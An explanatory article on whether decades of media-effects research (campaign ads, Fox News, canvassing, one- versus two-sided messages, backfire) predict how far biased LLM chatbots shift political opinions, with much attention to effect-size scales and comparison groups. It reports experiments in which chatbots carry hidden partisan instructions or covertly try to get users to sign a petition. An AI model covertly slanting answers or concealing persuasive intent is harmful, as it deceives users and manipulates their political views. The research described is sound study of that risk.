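# Do media-effects experiments predict how far a biased chatbot shifts political opinions?

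## What is a biased chatbot, and how is a shift in opinion measured?

Media-effects research studies how news, advertising and other messages change what people believe and how they vote. In its standard political experiment, researchers show some people a one-sided message, which gives the case for a position and leaves out or dismisses the case against it. They show other people something else, then ask everyone the same questions. Since 2024, researchers have run similar experiments with chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Whether anyone could have forecast the chatbot results from the decades of work on ads and articles depends partly on how researchers calculate and report the results, because two experiments can produce very different numbers for the same amount of persuasion.

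In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had Democrats and Republicans learn about political topics from a chatbot with hidden instructions to take a side. One topic was covenant marriage, a type of marriage license, available in three US states, that requires counseling before the wedding and narrows the grounds for divorce. Conservatives tend to favor it. A Democrat who had never heard of it might ask the chatbot what it is, without seeing the instruction that the software attaches to the question. That instruction tells the model to respond as a "radical right US Republican" who supports covenant marriage, to keep words like "Republican" and "conservative" out of the answer, and to avoid the first person. About four in five conversations on such topics opened with a plain "what is" question.

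### Three kinds of slant

Researchers told that chatbot to lean right, but many chatbots lean without being told to. This latent slant comes from training, and much of it seems to come from the late stage in which developers tune a model on human examples and ratings so that it behaves like an assistant. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave policy questions to three model families before and after that stage, and all three moved left. When Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked 18 tuned models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump a hundred times each, 16 picked Biden every time.

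A chatbot's text can be accurate and still have a latent slant. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) asked the model GPT-4o for factual summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. People who read these summaries gave somewhat more liberal opinions afterwards than people who read Wikipedia's account.

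Bias is also hard to define, because the word suggests a distance from neutral and there is no agreed definition of neutral. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore prefer to speak of the positions a model expresses. Those positions depend on how a question is worded. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that swapping one contested term for another, with the substance unchanged, reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models (those anyone can download) and in 4.2% for closed ones. The positions also depend on the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes work by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models gave less liberal answers once the prompt identified the user as conservative. A latent slant is therefore a tendency across many conversations, and any single user may see more of it, less of it or none.

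A covertly biased chatbot gives people information or advice with a partisan slant that its operator added and did not disclose. The covenant-marriage chatbot is an example, and building it took a few sentences of hidden text.

A persuasion-instructed chatbot is prompted to move the user toward a stated position or candidate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults over 707 political issues. One of their prompts was simply "Be as persuasive as you can". Fisher's chatbot, by contrast, was instructed to play a character and support a side, rather than to convince the user.

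A chatbot instructed to persuade people may not tell them so. The chatbot in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had instructions to get people to sign a petition without revealing that it was trying to. In the condition that Aldahoul and colleagues call "explicit", only the model saw the explicit instruction, while users saw an ordinary chat box. For each experiment, readers therefore need to know what the model was instructed to do and what the users knew about it.

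Averaging across different kinds of biased chatbot gives misleading results. Aldahoul and colleagues ran the same models with and without instructions to argue a side. Without the instructions, the models changed the share of people choosing their side by −0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The instructions added 10.6 points to that. The pooled figure, 3.5 points, is far from the effect in either condition.

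### Random assignment and the average treatment effect

Democrats who seek out a conservative chatbot probably differ from Democrats who don't, so comparing the two groups in ordinary life would reveal little about the chatbot. Random assignment deals with this. If chance alone decides who gets which message, the groups are alike on average in everything else, and a difference in their later opinions is the work of the message (give or take sampling noise). The average treatment effect is that difference:

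average treatment effect = average opinion in the group that got the message − average opinion in the comparison group

Most of these experiments also use forced exposure, in which the researcher decides which message the participant sees. This gives the researcher control over nearly everything in an ad but less of a chatbot conversation, because the participant writes half of it and can choose to write nothing. In 391 of the chats that Aldahoul and colleagues set up, the participant let the three-minute timer run out without typing a word. The researchers kept these people in their main analysis, a practice called intention-to-treat, which measures the effect of offering the conversation.

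An average effect of 2 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by 2 points, or that one person in ten moved by 20 while the rest didn't move. It could also mean that some people moved a long way toward the message while others moved away from it.

A single experiment can also produce several plausible figures for the same shift in opinion. Potter and colleagues had US voters divide 100 points between Biden and Trump, discuss the candidates' policies with a chatbot that had no instruction to persuade, and divide the points again. Average support for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4, a change of 1.6 points. The paper's abstract leads with the vote margin among the same people, which widened from 0.7% to 4.6%, or 3.9 points. In the margin, anyone who gives a candidate more than 50 points counts as a whole vote for that candidate, so moving from 50 to 55 adds as much as moving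 from 50 to 100.

Both numbers compare people's opinions with their own earlier opinions, so neither is a treatment effect. Thinking about politics for several minutes can change people's opinions by itself. The experiment therefore included a control group of 240 other voters, who wrote down their thoughts on the candidates without a chatbot. Measured against that group, the effect was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model, and this is the range to compare with other experiments.

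### Compared with what?

The choice of comparison group can change the answer as much as the choice of message. The history summaries show it well, because Shu and colleagues tested four versions on one scale, where 1 is extremely conservative and 5 is extremely liberal. Opinions averaged 3.67 after a summary with a deliberately liberal framing, 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summary, 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.36 after a conservative framing. How persuasive was the liberal summary? Against the default summary its effect is 0.10. Against Wikipedia it is about twice that, and against the conservative summary it is 0.31. The text is the same each time, and the answer triples. (Everybody in the experiment read something, so its effect compared with reading nothing is unknown.)

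A neutral chatbot, used as the baseline for measuring a biased one's effect, can itself shift opinions. Fisher and colleagues tested two obscure policies that liberals usually support, a law against wildlife trafficking and zoning for apartment buildings. The neutral chatbot shifted both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on these topics. The liberal chatbot therefore showed almost no effect relative to the neutral one, even though it had also shifted opinions. The conservative chatbot's measured effect, in turn, included the neutral chatbot's liberal shift. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, people who talked with a balanced chatbot ended up with the same opinions as people who had no conversation. Researchers need both a neutral-chatbot group and a no-conversation group to tell whether the neutral chatbot shifts opinions.

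In other designs, the control group does the same activity but on an unrelated topic. Control participants in *DeliberationBench* (2026) chatted with the bot about travel. This precaution made sense because half of the study's topics concerned how chatbots and humans should interact, and talking to any chatbot might change a person's mind about that. The equivalent in advertising research is a placebo ad. In experiments on the 2016 presidential campaign, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck showed the control group an ad for car insurance (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, 2020).

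The cleanest way to compare an old medium with a new one is to test both in a single experiment. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) does this for one immigration question. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate, some talked to a chatbot arguing the same side, and some watched an unrelated video. Both effects are measured against the group that watched the unrelated video. Such designs are uncommon, and most comparisons between ads and chatbots have to draw on separate studies that use different scales.

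### Converting between scales

A scale point here means one hundredth of the range of an opinion scale:

scale points = 100 × difference in averages ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

Coppock and colleagues found that the average ad moved a candidate's favorability by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5. That scale has four steps between its ends, so the shift is 0.049 ÷ 4 = 0.012 of the scale's length, or about 1.2 scale points out of 100. Shifts measured on a scale from 0 to 100 need no conversion.

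Shifts in votes are measured in percentage points. If an ad raises a candidate's support from 50% to 51%, that is one percentage point, or one more supporter in every hundred people. Opinions can move by several scale points without anyone changing sides, or a few people near the middle can change sides while the average hardly moves. Some media studies use a third unit, the persuasion rate, which is the share of people reached by a message and not already convinced who change their choice because of it. In the ad example, half of the audience already supported the candidate, so the one new supporter comes from the other fifty people, and the persuasion rate is 2%.

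Many papers report effects in standard deviations instead. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average, and dividing an effect by it gives Cohen's *d*. Shu and colleagues report the default summary's effect both as 0.10 on the five-answer scale (2.5 scale points) and as a *d* of 0.14, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.7. If opinions on another issue were spread twice as widely, the same movement of 2.5 scale points would give a *d* of 0.07, and a reader comparing the two values would think that one message was half as strong as the other. Converting *d* back into scale points requires that sample's standard deviation.

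Fisher and colleagues scored each person's change of opinion from −6 to 6 and fitted an ordinal logistic regression, a model for ranked categories. On topics that conservatives usually support, the coefficient for Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot was 0.98. This is a difference in log odds, not in points on the scale. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Raising *e* to the power 0.98 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. Under the model, the odds that a Democrat's change exceeded any given amount were therefore about 2.7 times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one.

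How many more people an odds ratio of 2.7 puts past a given threshold on the scale depends on the share of the neutral group that passed it. If that share was 50%, it rises to 73%, but if it was 2%, it rises only to about 5%. The average movement is the sum of these changes in share over every threshold, so calculating it from the coefficient requires the full spread of answers in the neutral group.

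Before the chat, participants could answer "I don't know enough to say," which counted as zero. They no longer had that option after the chat, so some of the measured change is people forming an opinion they didn't have before.

Odds ratios also depend on the comparison group. Compared with a baseline of neutral or no conversation, Aldahoul and colleagues' conservative-steered models had an odds ratio of 2.16 toward the conservative side, and their liberal-steered models had one of 0.65, which is 1.54 toward the liberal side. Comparing the conservative-steered models directly with the liberal-steered ones gives a ratio of 2.16 ÷ 0.65, or 3.3. The paper's main contrasts also compare the two steered groups with each other, so they would exaggerate the chatbot's relative effect if quoted next to the effect of a political ad that researchers compared with a car insurance ad.

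| Experiment | Effect as reported | Compared with | Scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coppock and colleagues, campaign ads | 0.049 on a 1-to-5 scale | car-insurance ad | 1.2 |
| Shu and colleagues, default AI summaries | 0.10 on a 1-to-5 scale | Wikipedia summaries | 2.5 |
| Potter and colleagues, latent slant in conversation | 1.5 to 2.3 on a 0-to-100 scale | writing down one's thoughts | 1.5 to 2.3 |
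| Hackenburg and colleagues, average persuasion-instructed chatbot | 9.4 on a 0-to-100 scale | no persuasive conversation | 9.4 |
| Fisher and colleagues, Democrats with a covertly conservative chatbot | ordinal logit coefficient of 0.98 | neutral chatbot on the same topic | needs more data |

Even the rows with a number in the last column differ in more than the medium. The ads were about presidential candidates, and nearly everyone already had a view on them, while the conversations in Hackenburg's study were about single policies and lasted nine minutes on average.

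### What a prediction has to get right

A forecast based on the older media-effects experiments can be right or wrong about which way and how far opinions shift, whose opinions change, and how long the change lasts.

The direction of the shift is the easiest part to forecast. People should move toward the position the chatbot favors, and movement away from it, called backfire, would count against that forecast. But almost any theory of persuasion predicts movement toward the chatbot's position, so getting the direction right is little evidence for any particular theory. Size is harder to forecast, and the forecast has to be in scale points relative to a similar comparison group. If the forecast is 1 point and the observed shift is 9, the direction is right but the size is wrong by a factor of nine.

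Researchers also ask whose opinions shift, and above all whether people follow a counter-attitudinal message, one that argues against their own beliefs or their own party. Aldahoul and colleagues registered in advance a prediction that people would shift about equally whether or not the model argued against their party. In their pooled results, people shifted less when it did, which was also the reverse of what their pilot study had suggested. Any such test is complicated by how much room people have left to move on the scale. The Biden supporters in Potter and colleagues' experiment began at about 93 out of 100, so a pro-Biden chatbot could hardly have moved them further, and their lack of change is poor evidence that they resisted it.

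Measuring how long a shift lasts requires a second survey. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect of conversations with one model, GPT-4o, remained. A forecast about duration should name a date and give the remaining shift in scale points as well as the percentage that remains, since 40% of a 9-point shift is more than a full 2-point shift.

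## How far do one-sided ads, articles and broadcasts move opinion?

Someone forecasting the chatbot results would probably have started with campaign ads, since researchers have tested hundreds of them in randomized experiments. The usual estimate of about one scale point is for a single ad about a famous candidate. Effects have been larger for television channels that people watch for years, and for messages about candidates and policies that voters barely know.

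### A single campaign ad

Coppock and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment in each of 29 weeks between March 2016 and the presidential election that November. Each time, the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans, who were randomly assigned to watch either a campaign ad or a car-insurance ad and then answered a short survey. The series covers 49 ads, 59 comparisons and 34,000 people.

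The ads shifted a candidate's favorability by an average of 1.2 scale points, which is small but probably not zero. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 0.2 to 2.2 points. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.1, so the ads may not have changed them.

Coppock and colleagues checked whether the average was small because large shifts in opposite directions cancelled out, and found little sign of it. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally. Attack ads worked about as well as ads praising a candidate, and campaign ads worked about as well as ads from outside groups. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects across experiments was 0.07 on the five-point scale, equivalent to 1.75 points on a 0–100 scale. Even an ad two standard deviations better than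 average would have moved favorability by less than 5 points on the 0–100 scale.

The one partial exception was among Democrats. Ads that helped the Democratic side moved them by 2.7 scale points in the intended direction, while ads that helped the Republican side moved them by −0.7, which is indistinguishable from zero. Both kinds of ad moved Republicans by about 1 point, and neither shift was statistically significant. The evidence on pro-Republican ads is thinner, because the researchers tested 30 ads attacking Trump and only 11 attacking Clinton.

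The weekly results varied much more than the average suggests, from nearly −0.5 to more than +0.5 on the five-point scale, mostly because of sampling noise. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant weeks, readers would have seen one large positive effect in October and three negative ones, and someone would probably have proposed a theory to explain them. That is a good reason for a forecaster to put little weight on any single older experiment with a striking result.

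*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by analyzing every test of a candidate video that US campaigns ran on the commercial platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The 146 experiments covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 participants. All the ads supported Democrats or attacked Republicans, and the control groups watched public service videos on subjects such as smoking.

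On a 0-to-100 scale, the average ad moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018 races below the presidential level, by 1.2 points in similar races in 2020, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Participants rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate from 0 to 10, and the researchers multiplied the answers by 10. The 2018 figure is the least reliable because, in some of that year's surveys, people who had watched the placebo video were more likely to answer "no opinion". The main analysis dropped those answers, which could have shifted the average.

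The ads' effects also varied, with a standard deviation of about half the average effect. Ads that work 50% better or worse than average are therefore not unusual, and that difference can matter in a close race. But Hewitt and colleagues couldn't find out what the better ads had in common. Research assistants rated each ad on features that academics or consultants think matter, such as its tone, its messenger and the emotions it tried to stir up, and almost none of these predicted success from one set of elections to the next. Offering new facts about a candidate was no more reliable a predictor than trying to make viewers angry. The closest thing to a consistent pattern was that "pushier" ads did more for favorability in both sets of 2020 races, though not for voting intentions. A forecaster could therefore estimate the average ad's effect fairly well, but would do poorly at predicting the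 effect of a particular ad.

All these experiments made participants see the material and asked their opinions straight afterwards. Outside surveys, people can scroll past. *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) reports an experiment run with a Democratic-leaning group, which showed gun-control ads on Facebook and Instagram in randomly chosen Florida ZIP codes before the 2018 midterm elections. Viewers watched for at least three seconds more than 1.1 million times but reached the end only about 118,000 times. The estimated effect on the Democratic share of the vote was −0.04 percentage points, with an interval from about −1.7 to 1.6, so the experiment couldn't have detected an effect of the size that surveys find. Combining this result with those of three earlier field experiments on digital ads gave an estimate of 0.7 points, give or take 0.4.

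### Campaigns in real elections

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, argued that the best estimate of campaign contact's effect on vote choice in a general election is zero. They averaged the results of 40 existing field experiments in a meta-analysis and added nine new studies. In the existing experiments, contact during the last two months before a general election changed vote choice by 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. Most of this evidence concerns mail, phone calls and canvassing. Kalla and Broockman are less sure about television and online ads, which account for only a handful of the estimates.

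Incompetent campaigning doesn't seem to be the reason. Kalla and Broockman's own studies followed Working America, which sends canvassers to voters' doors. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, its visits raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points. In the experiments measured in the last two months of the 2016 general election, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, which is essentially zero.

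Their explanation is that campaign messages are redundant for voters in a general election. Voters know each candidate's party, which is enough for most of them to decide. After months of news coverage, they have also probably heard every argument that matters to them by October. Earlier in the year, campaign contact seemed to move people by about 2 points when researchers surveyed them right away (the interval just includes zero), but such effects had mostly faded by election day.

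Zero is the average effect, and campaigns can sometimes beat it. Working America used its early experiments to find voters who responded, then concentrated on people like them. In a summary for a general audience, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that this approach gained 5.6 more presidential votes per 100 conversations in one state than choosing voters by polling and intuition. The late results behind that number come from comparing voters over time rather than from random assignment, so they deserve less confidence than the findings of zero effect.

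### Fox News and the persuasion rate

Economists who study the media often work with votes in whole towns, where most people never saw the message. To get a persuasion rate from such data, they divide by the difference in reach as well as by the share of people not already convinced:

persuasion rate = difference in outcome ÷ (difference in share of people reached × share not already convinced)

In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan apply the formula to a laboratory experiment that Ansolabehere and Iyengar ran during elections in California in the early 1990s. Of the people who saw a 30-second ad, 56.8% chose the party that sponsored it, compared with 53.0% of the control group. Everyone in the ad group and no one in the control group saw the ad, so the difference in reach is 1, and 47% of people were not already convinced. The persuasion rate is 0.038 ÷ (1 × 0.47), or about 8%.

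DellaVigna and Kaplan studied the arrival of Fox News, a cable channel well to the right of the other television networks, which began broadcasting in October 1996. Cable companies added it in some towns years before others. After adjusting for the makeup of each town and its cable system, DellaVigna and Kaplan found no sign that the towns that got it early had been more Republican beforehand or had been moving that way. Across the 9,256 towns they compared, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 where Fox News was on cable. Towns were not assigned at random, so an unmeasured difference between them could explain part of this.

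Turning those points into a persuasion rate takes one adjustment. Fox News could win over Democrats, but it could also bring people to the polls who would have stayed at home, and a converted Democrat changes the vote share more because the other side loses a vote too. After some algebra, the share not already convinced cancels out and the formula becomes

f = (v₁ − v₀) ÷ (e₁ − e₀) × (t₁ × t₀ ÷ d)

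Here *v* is the Republican share of the two-party vote, *e* is the share of residents who watch Fox News, *t* is turnout and *d* is Democratic voters as a share of all adults. A 1 marks towns that had the channel on cable, and a 0 marks towns that didn't. Turnout was 56% in both kinds of town and *d* was just under 31%, so the last term comes to 1.024.

When DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns within the same congressional district, cable access raised the Republican share by 0.42 points and the audience by 12.71 points:

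1.024 × 0.0042 ÷ 0.1271 = 0.034

When they compared towns within the same county, the vote shift was larger and the audience shift smaller:

1.024 × 0.0069 ÷ 0.0860 = 0.082

Fox News therefore convinced roughly 3% to 8% of its viewers who weren't already voting Republican, if a viewer is anyone who recalled watching in the past week. If viewers are only those who recorded at least one full half-hour in a week-long diary, the same votes come from a much smaller audience, and the rates rise to 12% and 28%. The abstract of DellaVigna and Kaplan's 2006 working paper gave only the 3% to 8% range, while the version published in 2007 gives 3% to 28%.

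The shift of 0.4 to 0.7 points for Fox News was measured among all voters in a town, although cable access had added only 9 to 13 viewers for every hundred residents. A 2016 campaign ad produced a similar shift, 0.7 points, but only people who watched the ad were counted. The similar figures therefore don't show that a channel has no more effect than a commercial.

Persuasion rates put the effects of a single ad and Fox News on the same scale, but the treatments are still different. If half the audience already supported the candidate, a shift of 0.7 points from one ad is a persuasion rate of 1.4%. A Fox News viewer in 2000 might have watched up to four years of programs, and the channel chose the stories and guests each day. Republican Senate candidates gained about 0.7 points in towns with Fox News, including in races that the channel hardly covered, and part of the gain came from higher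 turnout. DellaVigna and Kaplan interpret the Senate result as a general shift toward the right.

A channel's effect can also change over time. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the approximate size of the 2000 estimate with new data and found that the effect on presidential elections grew until 2008, as the audience got larger and the coverage more conservative. Dividing that effect by the hours watched wouldn't give the effect of one broadcast, because viewers chose to watch and the effect probably doesn't grow in proportion to the hours. Researchers later randomized viewing by paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN. Coppock and colleagues faced the reverse problem. They measured the effect of one more ad in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, and they say they can't tell what effect the whole campaign had.

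The effect of newspapers is in the same range as that of Fox News. Gerber, Karlan and Bergan gave people free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* before a 2005 election for governor. The Democratic share of the vote was 36.3% among recipients and 29.1% in the control group, which DellaVigna and Kaplan convert into a persuasion rate of 11%. The estimate is rough because the experiment included only 1,011 people, and again the treatment was a steady supply of articles rather than one.

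### When does leaving out the other side work?

Campaign ads are almost always one-sided, but they might persuade better if they mentioned the other side. During the Second World War the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues tested this idea for the US Army, which wanted soldiers to expect a long war against Japan even after Germany's defeat. One radio program gave only reasons to expect a long war, and another also mentioned reasons to expect a short one. Overall, the two programs worked about equally well. The one-sided program worked better on soldiers who already expected a long war and on those with less schooling, while the two-sided program worked better on soldiers who had disagreed at the start and on high-school graduates. This is probably because people who know the opposing arguments notice when a speaker leaves them out.

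Allen, Hale and colleagues later compared different versions of 17 messages in *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990). Messages that raised the opposing arguments and refuted them persuaded best. One-sided messages came next, and messages that mentioned the opposing arguments without answering them came last. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis found the same order for subjects other than consumer advertising. It drew on 107 studies and 20,111 participants, according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*.

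O'Keefe also found that, on those subjects, people considered a source more credible when it raised and refuted the other side than when it left the other side out. Mentioning the other side without refuting it didn't make the source more credible, and it persuaded fewer people than leaving it out. So silence about the opposing case helps a persuader who has no good answer to it.

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices, including whether to use a one-sided or two-sided message. The average difference in persuasiveness between the better and worse versions was typically a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. They also calculated the range in which the next similar study's result would probably fall, and it usually included results where the "worse" version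 was more persuasive. Specifying the audience or circumstances more closely didn't help much.

They call these differences small, and they are by the standards of experimental psychology. But on a 0-to-100 opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would be 5 points, several times the whole effect of a presidential ad. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since many of the 1,149 studies had nothing to do with elections. Still, the gap shows how much a forecast can depend on which part of the older literature it draws on.

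This research also suggests that a chatbot's effect depends on what kind of chatbot it is. Someone who asks a covertly biased chatbot what covenant marriage is has probably never heard the case against it, and so has little reason to notice that it is missing. A chatbot that is instructed to persuade and answers users' objections is more like the refuting messages, which were the most persuasive in these experiments, than like a campaign ad.

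### Candidates and unfamiliar policies

Kalla and Broockman's clearest evidence on familiarity comes from a 2016 canvass in North Carolina. Working America's canvassers argued for the Democratic candidates for president and the Senate, with no detectable effect. Before leaving, they handed over leaflets about two other races, for governor and for a seat on the state Supreme Court, but said almost nothing about them. The court election was nonpartisan, so voters had no party label to go by. The leaflet apparently raised support for the recommended judge by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 9 percentage points by Kalla and Broockman's rule of thumb, though the interval is wide, from about 1 to 17 points.

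In the pooled results, campaign contact had larger effects in primaries and ballot measures (public votes on a policy), where voters had no party label to guide them. This was true even close to election day.

| Message | What people were deciding | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| One ad, 2016 (Coppock and colleagues) | favorability of presidential candidates | 1.2 scale points |
| One ad, 2020 (Hewitt and colleagues) | vote for president | 0.8 scale points |
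| One ad, 2018 (Hewitt and colleagues) | vote for lower offices | 2.3 scale points |
| Late campaign contact (Kalla and Broockman) | vote in general elections | 0.1 percentage points |
| Campaign contact (Kalla and Broockman) | vote on ballot measures | 3.2 percentage points |
| Campaign contact (Kalla and Broockman) | vote in primaries | 4.5 percentage points, interval includes zero |

The ballot-measure estimate is about 25 times the late general-election estimate, although both come from real campaigns using much the same methods. An average of the whole column would not describe any of these situations, so there is no single media effect to extrapolate to chatbots.

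A forecaster would have to pick the row that matches the chatbot's subject. For a conversation about Biden and Trump, like those in Potter and colleagues' experiment, the ad results suggest a shift of about 1 scale point. For a little-known policy such as covenant marriage, the closest match is the ballot measures, which suggest 3 points or more. "Or more" is a reasonable guess because those votes followed real campaigns, in which other messages competed for attention, whereas a chatbot experiment shows people one message and asks for their opinion minutes later.

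## Do people move toward the other party's message or away from it?

A covertly biased chatbot talks to people from both parties, so many of its users would normally reject the position it favors. Researchers disagree about how people respond to a message that contradicts their views. Motivated reasoning theorists expect them to resist it, and sometimes to move away from it. Supporters of the rival account, parallel persuasion, expect them to move toward it about as much as anyone else does.

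### Motivated reasoning and backfire

According to the theory of motivated reasoning, people want to reach accurate conclusions, but they also want to reach conclusions they already like. When the second motive is stronger, they look for faults in unwelcome evidence and readily accept welcome evidence.

In a classic 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported the death penalty and students who opposed it the same mixed evidence on whether it deters crime. As Guess and Coppock (2018) recount in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, the supporters reported becoming more supportive and the opponents more opposed.

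Charles Taber and Milton Lodge brought the theory into political science in 2006. They described three biases: people rate arguments for their own side as stronger, put more effort into arguing against the other side's, and prefer to look for information that agrees with them. The third, selective exposure, can't operate when an experiment assigns people a message. The first two still could, but neither is a change of opinion. Someone can think an argument is weak, argue against it and still end up slightly closer to its position.

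Nyhan and Reifler (2010) describe in *When Corrections Fail* how resisting a message can lead to backfire. A person who argues hard against a message has to call up reasons for the opposite view, and if enough come to mind, may report a more extreme opinion than before.

In four experiments in 2005 and 2006, Nyhan and Reifler had people read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some versions of each article also corrected the claim. Participants then rated their agreement with the false or unsupported belief on a five-point scale, and Nyhan and Reifler modeled the answers as

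agreement = β₀ + β₁ × correction + β₂ × ideology + β₃ × correction × ideology + β₄ × knowledge

*Correction* is 1 for people who read the correction and 0 for everyone else, so its effect on a given person is β₁ + β₃ × ideology. If that sum is negative, the correction worked; if it is zero, the person resisted the correction; and if it is positive, the correction backfired.

Corrections often failed in the ideological group most inclined to hold the false belief, and in several cases they strengthened the belief. In the best-known case, conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had, according to Poynter (2016).

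### Failed replications and parallel persuasion

Other researchers had trouble replicating the effect. In an early version of their work, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 36 topics with 8,100 people and found backfire on one, the Iraqi weapons, according to Poynter. The final version, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), covered five experiments on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and reported no backfire from any correction. Liberals responded significantly to the correction on 85% of issues, conservatives on 83% and moderates on 96%, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018).

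Those experiments measured beliefs about facts, and a person can accept a corrected crime figure while keeping the same opinion about prisons. Alexander Coppock, who also led the study of 2016 campaign ads, addresses opinions in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021). He argues that facts and arguments move people from different groups in the same direction and by about the same amount, even though the groups start and finish far apart. The typical shift is small, about 5 percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation. Coppock concedes that the strong form of his hypothesis, that everyone moves equally, is easy to disprove. The weak form is that no group moves away from the message.

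One of Coppock's examples is an op-ed by the Republican senator Rand Paul, who proposed a flat income tax of 14.5%. Coppock and two colleagues had some participants read it and others read nothing, then asked everyone about a flat tax on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the op-ed moved Republicans 1.13 toward a flat tax on that scale (19 scale points) and Democrats 0.54 (9 scale points). In a second sample, of people who work in or around policymaking, the shifts were 9 scale points for Republicans and 5 for Democrats, though the Democrats' shift could be noise. The op-ed identified Paul as a Republican. In it, he also raised and answered two objections to his plan, which tends to persuade better than ignoring the other side.

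Guess and Coppock revisited the death-penalty study. In the original, every student saw evidence on both sides, so nobody could tell what effect one-sided evidence would have had. In the new version, about 680 people with firm views each read two invented research reports, in one of six combinations of favorable, unfavorable and inconclusive findings. Each unfavorable report lowered support for the death penalty among its supporters by 0.33 on a seven-point scale, or 5.5 scale points (percent of the scale's range). A favorable report raised support among opponents by about 1 scale point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Beliefs about deterrence moved more evenly, with both groups shifting by about 16 or 17 scale points between two unfavorable reports and two favorable ones.

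Their minimum-wage experiment used short videos, and the comparison group saw one from each side. Two videos in favor of a higher minimum wage raised support by 13 scale points among people who had opposed it and by 6 among people who had favored it. Two videos against it lowered support by 8 points among those in favor and by 2 among those opposed. In both cases the people who disagreed with the videos moved further, but probably because they had more room to move. Supporters who saw the mixed pair already averaged about 6.3 out of 7.

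A third experiment, on gun control, took place days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, and the evidence barely shifted anyone's opinion. Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimates for supporters and opponents were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of them were statistically significant.

### Resistance without backfire

Averages like these can't rule out backfire in individuals. Guess and Coppock therefore also compared the spread of opinions in each group, since people moving in opposite directions would widen it. They found no widening on gun control. On the minimum wage, one mixed pair of videos widened the spread, which could mean that a few people moved backwards or only that some moved further than others.

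It is harder to say how unequal the movement can be and still count as "parallel." The flat-tax op-ed moved Republicans on Mechanical Turk about twice as far as Democrats. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues' *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), in which five political scientists discuss the book, John Sides asks whether motivated reasoning might be holding one party back when the other moves two or three times as much. Andrew Little thinks researchers were wrong to expect motivated reasoning to cause backfire, because in his theoretical models it often just weakens the effect of information. Sides thinks the case against backfire has largely been won, partly because Nyhan and Reifler later worked with Wood and Porter on the question. But even without backfire, one party could move as much as the other or less, and a forecaster needs to know which to expect.

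Distrust could also produce weaker movement, without any wish to reach a particular conclusion. In a 2019 draft of the book, Coppock illustrates this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence:

new belief = (*p* × *a*) ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose a climate skeptic thinks there is a 1% chance that the climate is changing, then reads a scientific report that it is. The skeptic thinks there is a 99% chance that scientists would write such a report if it were true, and a 98% chance that they would write it if it were false. The report barely changes the skeptic's belief, raising it to 1.01%. If the skeptic had thought there was only a 50% chance of such a report when the claim was false, the belief would have risen to about 2%. By this logic, a slanted answer should have more effect on someone who thinks the chatbot is a neutral reference than on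 someone who thinks it would take that side whatever the facts were.

### Arguments and party labels

Coppock's hypothesis covers facts and arguments but not what he calls group cues, which are messages about who supports what. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. The two groups move in opposite directions, but they are responding to who supports the bill rather than to any argument for it.

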